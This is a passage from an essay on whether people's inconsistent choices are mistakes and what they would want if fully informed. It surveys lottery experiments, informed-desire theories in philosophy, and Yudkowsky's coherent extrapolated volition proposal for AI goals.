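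Suppose two nurses turn down a better-paid job at another hospital, one out of loyalty to her patients and the other because she dreads moving house. They rank the two jobs identically. But if the patients were transferred to the other hospital, only the loyal nurse would have a reason to follow them. An observer who knew what each nurse cared about could predict this and give better advice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common measure. A person who can't say whether a year with her ailing father is worth more than a year of research isn't necessarily confused about either. But a reward function has to rank one year above the other or rate them equally. If it rates them equally, adding a small bonus to the research year should make her prefer it, and for most people in her position it wouldn't. So a single reward function misdescribes her, however much data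 the observer has.

This explains Joe better than purification does. His values may be quite stable, since he cares about health and small pleasures both at the counter and at the mirror, but the balance between them changes. An observer could learn those values from his inconsistent choices and still not know how he would balance them next time, or how he ought to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as those for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate among themselves. That moves part of the problem from psychology to politics, where people disagree about standards too.

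Joel Leibo and colleagues go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, first circulated in 2024. They explain human behaviour without starting from preferences. In their model, a person in effect asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, and answers by completing a pattern she has learned from other people, including from their approval and disapproval. The theory also explains her preferences, largely by what she has learned from others. On this view, Joe behaves one way in a cafeteria and another at the gym because he has learned different things about each.

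The theory easily fits behaviour that changes with the situation, but a theory of this kind can fit almost any behaviour if "a situation like this" is defined narrowly enough. It also has to explain why some people defy everyone around them. Perhaps they are following examples they learned about elsewhere. If the theory is right about where preferences come from, Gabriel's worry about people who ask for little because they expect little applies far more widely. A woman who has learned that people like her don't go to university may never apply, and her choices could still be perfectly consistent.

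## What do people do when shown their own inconsistencies?

An economist who calls someone's choice a mistake is judging it by a standard that the person may not accept. The most direct way to find out whether she does is to show her that her choices break a rule and let her choose again. If she changes them to fit the rule, she has treated them as errors. If she understands the rule and keeps her choices, an adviser who corrects them is imposing a standard she rejects. Researchers have run experiments like this since the 1960s, almost always with lotteries, which are lists of prizes, each with a probability.

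### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In the usual dollar version, Nora will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She chooses between A and B, then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
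| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. A makes Nora a millionaire for certain, while B carries a small risk of leaving her with nothing. In the second problem she will probably win nothing anyway, so ten chances of $5 million look better than eleven chances of $1 million.

Under expected utility theory, no values that Nora could attach to the prizes would justify both choices. Write u for the value of a prize to her. If she chooses A over B, then

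u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.01 × u($0)

and taking 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0)

If she chooses D over C, the same steps give the opposite inequality.

She has broken the rule of independence, under which someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. In the table, the last column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D, so it gives her no reason to favour either option in a pair. Without that column, the two problems are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose closely related rule is called the sure-thing principle, first chose A and D himself. After setting out the tickets in this way, he switched from D to C, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

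Nora could reply that the last column does matter. If she chose B and drew ticket 1, she would know she had given up a certain million. If she chose D and drew ticket 1, she would have lost a lottery she expected to lose. Someone who cares about that difference has a reason to choose A and D.

Savage's defenders expected that people who understood the rule would want to follow it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 by giving people arguments for and against the rule and letting them reconsider their choices. Few changed their minds, but the study had only 29 subjects and the choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and people again violated the rule after reading the arguments. The violations formed a systematic pattern only after people had read the arguments. So at least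 for this rule, explanation alone doesn't persuade people to follow it.

### Asking people which rules they want

When an expert explains why a person's choice is wrong, she may revise it only out of embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by asking people, before showing them any choices, which rules they wanted to follow. If a person's choices later broke one of her rules, the researchers could confront her with her own earlier decision instead of their opinion.

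They ran the main experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage, coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30, and each person decided whether she wanted a given rule to choose for her. There were six standard rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Wanted the rule | Wanted its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 12% |
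| Dominance | If A gives a better chance than B of beating any given amount, pick A | 90% | 9% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 11% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick A mixed with C over B mixed with C | 83% | 14% |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, changing that part for both should not change your pick | 82% | 15% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always pick A over B | 85% | 5% |

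The opposites were unattractive on purpose. For example, the opposite of transitivity says that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included them because people might accept any rule an experimenter offers, or accept one to save effort. If so, they should have accepted the opposites nearly as often. (Six meaningless rules made the pairs harder to spot.)

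Real money depended on these decisions. If a subject had asked for transitivity and the researchers drew that decision for payment, they had her choose between A and B and between B and C. If she chose A over B and B over C, they played A for her. If she hadn't asked for the rule, she chose between A and C herself. People generally dislike having others choose for them, so an acceptance rate of about 85 percent, against roughly 10 percent for the opposite rules, is good evidence that the rules appeal to people in the abstract.

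In the second stage, everyone made 33 choices among actual lotteries, many of which had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Those who had asked for a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

The third stage put the conflicts on the screen. One example used these lotteries:

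- Black: a 20 percent chance of $10
- Grey: a 40 percent chance of $6
- White: a 20 percent chance of $7

Suppose a person picked black when offered black, grey and white, but grey when offered only black and grey. White is plainly worse than black, and its presence may make black look more attractive. If she had asked for the rule about irrelevant alternatives, the screen showed the rule beside her two choices, with a neutral explanation of which option followed from it. She could change either choice or both, give up the rule, or leave everything as it was. The researchers might pay her based on any of these decisions, old or new.

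Across 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. In the remaining 3 percent, they either changed their choices and also gave up the rule, or made changes that still broke it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as choices that people regard as mistakes. When people resolved a conflict by keeping either the rule or the choice, they kept the rule 79 percent of the time, compared with only 36 percent for the opposite rules. The 36 percent is still surprisingly high, and it suggests that some people change a choice just because they see on a screen that it conflicts with a rule.

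### Two rules or six?

These totals hide large differences between the rules.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |

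Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. They objected that the original tests treated every conflict as independent evidence, although one person could supply many of them, and that rules with more lotteries counted for more. So they calculated, for each person and rule, the share of violations she had corrected:

correction rate = (violations before − violations after) / violations before

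Bayle and colleagues then compared this rate for each rule with the rate for its opposite, because someone who would change her choices to fit any rule has not shown that she regards her original choices as mistakes. The rate was reliably higher than for the opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

A lack of evidence means different things for different rules. People changed their choice in 79 percent of conflicts with consistency, as often as with any other rule. But so few people had asked for the opposite of consistency that there were only seven conflicts to compare these with, too few for any test to show much. The evidence on independence is better because Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on that rule with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31 percent of conflicts with independence and 31 percent of conflicts with its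 opposite.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a preregistered online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The main result held. The average person corrected 21 percent of their violations of the rule, compared with 7 percent of their violations of its opposite. But 21 percent is far below the rate in the laboratory. And while 78 percent of people asked for the rule, 51 percent asked for its opposite, so at least 29 percent asked for both. Many of them can't have been reading closely, which makes it hard to say how many of the uncorrected violations people meant to keep.

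Someone might not correct a violation because she rejects the rule or because she doesn't see that she has broken it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people leave violations of independence uncorrected because they reject the rule, in line with what Slovic and Tversky found. They also point out that dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixed lotteries, which are hard to think about, so people may not recognise their violations even with the rule in front of them.

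For dominance, the second explanation is much more plausible. Dominance was the most popular rule, and few people who understood it would want a smaller chance of winning more. How researchers display the lotteries also matters a great deal. When a team in Bonn listed the prizes from smallest to largest in an experiment with its own lotteries, none of 112 people broke the rule. The same layout may have misled Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, because comparing their lotteries line by line could lead them to pick the worse one. If so, many of the 49 percent of dominance conflicts that people left unresolved were probably misunderstandings.

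People who think harder don't seem to accept the independence rule more readily. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the rule in 36 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did the two about equally often, changing their choices in 27 percent of cases and giving up the rule in 30 percent. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if everyone who understood independence accepted it.

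### Why the Bonn experiment came out the other way

The Bonn team reached almost the opposite conclusion about the rules in general. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, counted roughly 70 percent of the violations they could clearly classify as intentional and only 30 percent as mistakes. (The conference abstract *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, from 2023, seems to be an early report of the same experiment, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

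Herweg, Hippel and colleagues tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different form of consistency, under which two lotteries that give the same chances of the same prizes are interchangeable. They left out the rules' unattractive opposites, since a sensible rule may look better beside an absurd one, and called the rules "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. On average, 61 percent of subjects wanted a given rule to choose for them. Dominance was still popular, at 83 percent, but only 40 percent wanted branch independence. In the 2024 version of their paper, they frame the issue as whether people who break the rules would rather delegate their choices to someone who decides rationally. Judging by these figures, the answer depends heavily on which rule the delegate would follow.

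The lotteries also gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem a computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes were as follows:

| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent, so dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who takes the first and sees the number 90 come up gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. If she takes the second, the most she can miss out on is €21, when she gets €9 and could have had €30. A person who hates such regret may prefer the second lottery even though she understands that the first has better odds. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42 percent of 90 people chose the second lottery.

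The largest difference was in whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at how people responded to a violation only if they had asked for the rule. This leaves out anyone who never wanted the rule and would have happily kept breaking it. Herweg and colleagues let everyone revise, then classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making her choices fit it, and as intentional if she ended up declining the rule and still breaking it.

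When they applied the narrower selection to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 percent for dominance. So the two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest. People who want to follow a rule often treat their violations of it as mistakes, while people who don't want to follow it mostly stand by their choices.

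Even so, "intentional" may be too strong a word. Someone who broke a rule, had not asked for it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as having broken it on purpose. To count as having made a mistake, she had to go back and change a choice. People who click through because they are tired or bored therefore add to the intentional total. Herweg and colleagues considered this and point out that people had changed their minds about the rule itself in 29 percent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. This shows that some of them were paying attention, but in the other 71 percent nothing had changed except perhaps the person's understanding.

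Declining a rule also doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing with it. A person may agree with transitivity and still want to make her own choices, especially if she expects to follow it anyway. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge this about their own subjects, and the problem is greater in the Bonn study, where the count of intentional violations relies on people having declined the rule.

### Second thoughts about retirement

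Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did not ask people to judge abstract rules at all. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and described the same choice in several ways. In one version, a student chose between two plans that began with a coin toss:

- After heads, the safer plan paid $150,000 a year, and the riskier one led to a second toss between $225,000 and $108,000.
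- After tails, both plans led to a second toss between $108,000 and $52,000.

In another version, the student saw only the overall chances. The safer plan, for example, gave a 50 percent chance of $150,000 and a 25 percent chance of each of the two lower amounts. The two plans were the same as before, but 26 percent of the students who completed both sessions of the experiment at first made inconsistent choices across such versions.

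The researchers then put the two answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both questions or different ones. Students could change one answer, both or neither. To check whether students would change answers just because they were asked, the researchers also showed them pairs that were already consistent. Students revised 46 percent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 percent of the consistent ones.

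Among the 237 students who attended both sessions, held a few weeks apart, inconsistencies between versions fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible. Circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent, which fits what Bayle and colleagues found about transitivity. But no real money was at stake, and asking students whether two choices should match may hint that they should. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of showing people their inconsistencies carries this risk.

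One kind of inconsistency did not decline after students reconsidered their choices. They chose, for example, between a safe $72,000 a year and a coin toss for $108,000 or $52,000. Sometimes they saw only this choice, and sometimes they also saw, greyed out, the better or worse positions they might have been in. Some students chose differently when they saw these other positions, which are irrelevant under expected utility theory because they didn't happen.

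This may help explain the trouble with independence, because it was one of the simpler parts into which Benjamin and colleagues had broken that rule. Nora's defence of A and D also depends on what might have happened, as does the regret of the person who sees the number 90 come up. People seem fairly willing to treat circular choices as mistakes, but much less willing to agree that what might have happened should make no difference to them.

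### Which choice should give way?

Suppose an adviser wants to act on people's corrected preferences and decides to enforce every rule they have asked for. In 47 percent of the conflicts Nielsen and Rehbeck studied, he would be doing what people did themselves. In another 13 percent, he would enforce a rule that the person gave up after seeing what it required. In 37 percent, he would settle a conflict that the person had seen and left unresolved.

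Fatigue probably explains some of that 37 percent. People left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise under a rule and 40 percent at their last, though the difference could be chance. In a version where refusing a rule cost a dollar, which gave people more conflicts to review, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent. But some people may sincerely endorse both the rule and the choice that conflicts with it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that it is natural for a general principle to clash with a judgement about a particular case, and that a person need not, in general, abandon either. The record is the same whether a person is tired, confused or sincere about both, so an adviser who doesn't know which is true has no corrected preference to act on.

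Revising a choice is also behaviour, so it needs interpreting. Nielsen and Rehbeck explicitly assume that the later choice is the better guide to what someone wants, because by then she knows more about what the rule implies. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks that people are more honest in their first reactions, or that a screen full of rules makes them timid, would interpret the same revisions differently.

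A person who sincerely wants to obey a rule may have more than one way to do it. Independence rules out choosing both A and D, but Nora can satisfy it by switching from D to C, as Savage did, which makes her consistently cautious, or from A to B, which makes her consistently bold. Similarly, someone who picked black from three lotteries and grey from two could settle on either colour. So an adviser who knows only that Nora accepts the rule can't tell how much risk to take with her money. He has to see which choice she changes, and another day she might change the other one.

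In the retirement experiment, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the random error in students' choices fell by 70 percent over the two sessions, with no clear change in their average caution. This suggests that reconsidering mostly removed noise instead of pushing the students as a group towards safety or risk. But the estimate of average caution is imprecise, and the calculation assumes that everyone's true preferences obey expected utility theory.

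All of these choices were also unusually simple. The subjects in Bonn, at Cornell and in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study chose only among lotteries with stated probabilities and money prizes, so they could reasonably disagree only about risk and regret. In a moral choice, people may disagree about which differences matter, and their answers may shift with the order or wording of the questions. Someone who would save one stranger in the first of two situations and another in the second may be inconsistent, or may think it matters that one of the strangers is a child. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that researchers could use their method to ask which principles of fairness people want to follow, and what they do when their own decisions break them.

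## What would a person want if fully informed and thinking clearly?

Many philosophers think that what is really good for a person depends on her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she could reconsider everything, knowing all the relevant facts and making no errors of reasoning. The people in the experiments described earlier reconsidered only a few lotteries, in a few minutes. Economists who purify preferences mainly remove errors, but finding someone's idealised preferences also requires adding what she doesn't know, including what it would be like to live in ways she has never tried.

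The idea is easiest to accept when only one fact is missing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him, and it seems natural to say that he really wanted box B.

Lena's case is harder. She is a thirty-year-old accountant who paints in the evenings and can't decide whether to quit her job to paint full time. She doesn't know how good she could become, how she would cope with an irregular income, or what it is like to spend most days alone in a studio. Learning these things could change her aims, whereas Fred has a fixed aim and lacks only a fact about how to achieve it.

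In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the view that things are good for a person because she would want them if she were informed. On this view, painting is good for Lena because she would want to paint if she knew what it was like. A weaker view is that informed desires are only a reliable sign of what is good for a person. Painting might then be good for Lena because it would develop her talents, and she would want to paint once informed because she would notice this. Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of the stronger view in 1874, and his successors disagree about how to inform the person and what to ask her afterwards.

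### Four ways of informing Lena

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a person should expose her desires to the facts and keep the desires that survive, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), she draws on the accepted science of her day, other facts backed by public evidence, and logic, then repeatedly and vividly pictures everything that could affect what she wants. Suppose Lena fears an irregular income because she grew up with stories about a bankrupt uncle. If the fear fades as she keeps reminding herself that she has savings and could go back to accounting, it doesn't count towards what she should want. Her wish to paint could also fade once she pictures applying for grants.

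But a fully informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, while a version of her who knows everything has no wish to. Peter Railton dealt with this in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. The informed Lena knows how talented she is and has no need to test it, but she may want the real Lena to take a year's leave and find out.

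David Lewis, who had asked how to interpret Karl, proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under "full imaginative acquaintance". By valuing something he meant wanting to want it. Lena would have to imagine both lives accurately and ask herself which desires she would like to have, but she wouldn't need to know every fact. Lewis's "we" means the test concerns people like Lena as well as Lena herself.

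Michael Smith's version, from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, is about what a person has reason to do, which covers more than her own good. On this view, Lena has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Smith claims that all fully rational people would want the same thing for anyone in exactly her circumstances. Those circumstances include her talents and tastes, so the claim doesn't imply that everyone should paint. If fully rational people wouldn't agree in this way, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

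These tests can disagree. Suppose Lena craves the respect that people show an accountant, and no fact weakens the craving, but she wishes she didn't have it. The craving counts in favour of the secure job under Brandt's test but not under Lewis's. Under Railton's, whether it counts depends on whether her informed self would want her to go on caring about respect.

### Can one mind compare every life?

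To advise Lena, her informed self has to know what each life would be like for her. Sobel doubted in 1994 that this was possible. He argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make her unable to experience another as she otherwise would. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Similarly, after twenty years as a painter, Lena couldn't experience an office career the way someone who had never left it would.

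*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author, describes what Sobel considered the most plausible way round this. Lena would live one life, forget it completely, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and the process might drive her mad. Her judgement would also keep changing. If an informed Lena at 40 disagrees with an informed Lena at 60, it seems arbitrary to follow either.

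Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the problem lies in the adviser's character as well as her memory. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that a person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change her tastes. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute insensitivity, she would have to be the sort of person who lives it. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would take on each character so readily that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

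Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to a more modest theory, in which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. This theory helps with Lena's case, since she has to compare only two lives and already knows one of them well. But it makes what is good for her depend on her limitations. If she were incapable of grasping how lonely a studio would make her, that loneliness wouldn't count against painting.

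Another solution is to consult several advisers. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, crazy88 and the co-author consider a parliament in which many versions of Lena, informed at different times and by different routes, would vote on what she should do and trade votes with one another. None of them would have lived every life, so each might misjudge the others' lives. Somebody would also have to decide who gets a seat, and a parliament of ten painters and one accountant might well favour painting. They reply that the parliament only has to help us find out what Lena values, and needn't define it. That is reasonable, but it gives up the stronger view that her informed desires are what make painting good for her.

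### The same facts, presented differently

Velleman raised a problem that remains even if Lena can take in all the facts. A person can represent the same facts to herself in words, figures or pictures, and each may affect her desires differently. Suppose three in ten painters like Lena are making a living from their work after five years. She could dwell on the three who are or the seven who aren't. She could watch a film about a painter's first exhibition or one about a painter's eviction, and both could be vivid and true. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects reversed their choice between two disease programmes after a smaller change than this. Brandt tells us to picture the facts vividly, but he doesn't specify which picture to use.

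The best reply may be to borrow Bernheim and Rangel's method and count only the desires a person would have under every accurate presentation of the facts. This would give Lena a partial ranking. It might show that either career is better for her than staying awake every night worrying about the choice, but not which career is better.

The procedure also favours some values over others. The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that the procedure places thinking above intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny above spontaneous self-expression. The chapter treats this as unobjectionable, because people can't have a rational discussion without some commitment of this kind. It is still awkward for Lena, because she is trying to decide, among other things, how much spontaneous self-expression matters.

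### When the adviser is a stranger

Rosati's second argument applies even if a fully informed adviser is possible. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and an empathetic adviser would probably want her to stop. But if the woman herself has no empathy, it isn't clear why she should care what this adviser wants. As Norlin puts it, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

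Sobel replies that a good can suit a person before they know about it. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream once they tried it, it already suits them, and they have no reason to feel alienated from it. Similarly, when we ask locals which restaurants are good, we rely on better-informed people with tastes like ours, and we don't find this threatening.

This works well for ice cream, where the person's tastes stay the same and only her knowledge grows. It is less convincing for the woman without empathy, who would have to acquire a new way of responding to people. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the woman already wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser is closer to the person she wants to be, but Rosati's objection still applies if she has no such wish.

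Sobel suggested that a fully informed self, having experienced far better lives, might judge the actual person's life so limited that death would be preferable, as we might judge our own life after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. But this judgement may come from the contrast with those better lives, and the ordinary life may still be good for the person living it.

In a comment on the LessWrong article, Yudkowsky traces this to people's tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser used to a superb life would therefore experience Lena's as a terrible loss. Judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position also leads people into circular preferences, so he would remove this habit as part of the idealisation. The adviser would then compare Lena's life with the other lives open to her. This is probably the best reply, but like the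 doctor's correction of the unconscious patient's answers, it assumes that giving losses extra weight is an error.

### Why not go by what she wants now?

In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch asked a more basic question: if a person's desires make things good for her, why should we improve those desires first?

Enoch compares this with checking the time. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a better watch tracks it more accurately. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, so there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Lena's desires if they track what is good for her, but then something other than her desires makes painting good or bad for her. If her desires settle what is good for her, we should apparently accept them as they are. A glass of bleach would then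 be good for someone who wants to drink it because she thinks it is water. Enoch suspects that philosophers inform the desires only to avoid results like this, which they already know to be wrong.

Sobel answers that what the option would be like is an independent fact for the idealisation to get right. Suppose we want to find out which ice cream someone likes best. We vary the order of the samples and have her rinse her mouth between them, and we can do this in a blind test without any idea which flavour ought to win. These precautions give her accurate experience of each flavour, and her liking still settles which is her favourite. Similarly, if Lena wants to paint because she imagines long conversations in cafés, she wants something other than the life she would get. It makes sense to give more weight to a desire for painting as it really is.

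I think Sobel's reply succeeds for false beliefs, but it justifies less idealisation than many theories use. It gives a reason to show Lena what the two lives are like, but not to make her kinder, calmer or more consistent. It also depends on the accurate forecast that Sobel himself had questioned, and he acknowledges that an idealisation that can't guarantee one loses this justification. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already conceded that his argument doesn't work against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many of the leading defenders of idealisation do this.

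Donald Hubin's simpler alternative relies only on what a person already wants for its own sake, and uses information to work out how to get it. This works for Fred, who wanted the diamond all along. It helps less with Lena, because she doesn't yet know how much she wants either life for its own sake.

### Ideally coherent Caligula

Even a perfect account of what is good for Lena would not settle what is right. If she had young children, leaving a steady job might be best for her but unfair to them. Informed preferences can also be cruel, as Gabriel noted. In 1999, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an extreme example, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has no desires that conflict with his aim, and learning more about how his victims feel would only make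 him enjoy their suffering more.

Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, accepted in 2009 that such a Caligula would have good reason to torture people. She argued that this is less shocking once we realise how different he would have to be from any real human being. Other people would still have every reason to stop him. Smith thinks fully rational people would agree with each other, so he has to say that Caligula isn't fully rational. His evidence is that moral argument often produces agreement. But people who argue usually have a lot in common to begin with, and Gibbard's Caligula has almost nothing in common with his victims.

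The real Caligula may have been neither informed nor coherent, and we don't know how many cruel people would stay cruel if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. But full information and clear thinking don't guarantee that a cruel person would stop being cruel, so we can't define what is right as whatever an informed person would want.

### What would humanity want?

Yudkowsky extended idealisation from one person to everyone. He wanted a goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and thought its programmers should not write down their own moral principles, because they would get some of them wrong. He proposed instead that the machine should work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be, and had developed further together.

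The third condition goes beyond supplying facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. The fourth condition is needed because people's views develop through contact with other people, so a forecast of Fred thinking alone would miss much of what shapes him.

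Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping someone else should stop at the short distance, because people are bad at predicting such wishes and too eager to run other people's lives. He would let a machine go further, with precautions.

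When people disagree, the procedure considers how strong and clear their wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused wish held by 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear wish held by 10 percent. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the wish is far from what people want now. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. Where humanity's future depends on choices it hasn't yet made, the machine should keep the options open. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the machine should stop rather than guess.

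He gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which the procedure would correct. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants to harm the other, while wishes for everyone to do well add up.

These reasons for hope don't show that people would converge. More knowledge settles a disagreement only if the disagreement rests on a matter of fact. Two doctors may agree about everything that will happen to a dying patient and still disagree about whether an extra month of life is worth the pain. Thinking longer might make them disagree more, as each works out what his own principles imply. Yudkowsky accepts that "humanity wanted nothing coherent" is a possible result. He would let the programmers try a few ways of extrapolating to see whether one produces agreement, but wants to keep the search small. The limit matters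 because if they tried enough ways, one might produce agreement by chance.

People could also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20 percent of people would care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might then allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or exclude the 20 percent altogether. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights, because he expects to get several wrong and because imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the machine off. But if the judge rejected what humanity had converged on, the decision would rest on the judge's own values.

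Yudkowsky had doubts from the start. He wrote in the essay that it was already obsolete, because he had come to think that some of its rules for weighing disagreement might not belong in the machine's first version, where they could prevent people from agreeing on better ones. In his comment on the LessWrong article, he admitted that the machine's accurate model of how people decide would be very messy, and that turning it into coherent advice would take more than adding knowledge or running the model forward in time. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that the whole proposal was far out of reach for a first attempt at such a machine.

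Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead that people should negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, which doesn't require their values to converge. A devout person and an atheist may never want the same things, however much they learn, but they can agree that a medical assistant should keep their records private. Such agreements reflect what people want now, including their mistakes, and powerful groups may push others into bad bargains. But people can see and change what they have agreed to, while hardly anybody could check a forecast of what humanity would want after centuries of reflection.

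### Evidence for a preference nobody has acted on

Nobody has ever acted on a fully informed preference, but people often act on better-informed ones. If Lena takes six months' leave to paint, an observer can compare what she wanted before and after. If she also questions working painters and refuses to decide when she is tired, that is evidence of the conditions under which she trusts her own judgment. The experiments on reconsideration provide similar evidence about simpler choices.

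But such evidence shows at most the direction in which a person's wishes change as they learn more. Suppose Lena rates her wish to paint full time at 8 out of 10 before her leave, 6 after a month and 5 after six months. The wish is weakening, but it might recover in the third year, when painters begin to sell their work, so an observer can only guess what she would want if fully informed.

He could ask people who have lived both lives, as John Stuart Mill recommended for comparing pleasures. Yet former accountants who still paint after ten years are mostly those who did well at it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about Lena's prospects. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem by having people who couldn't decide about a major change, such as leaving a job, toss a virtual coin. Those whose coin came up for change were more likely to make it, and they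 were happier six months later than those whose coin came up against it. Because chance determined the advice, the difference can't be explained by more confident people choosing to change. Still, the participants were volunteers reporting their own happiness, and an average result for undecided people doesn't show what Lena would want.

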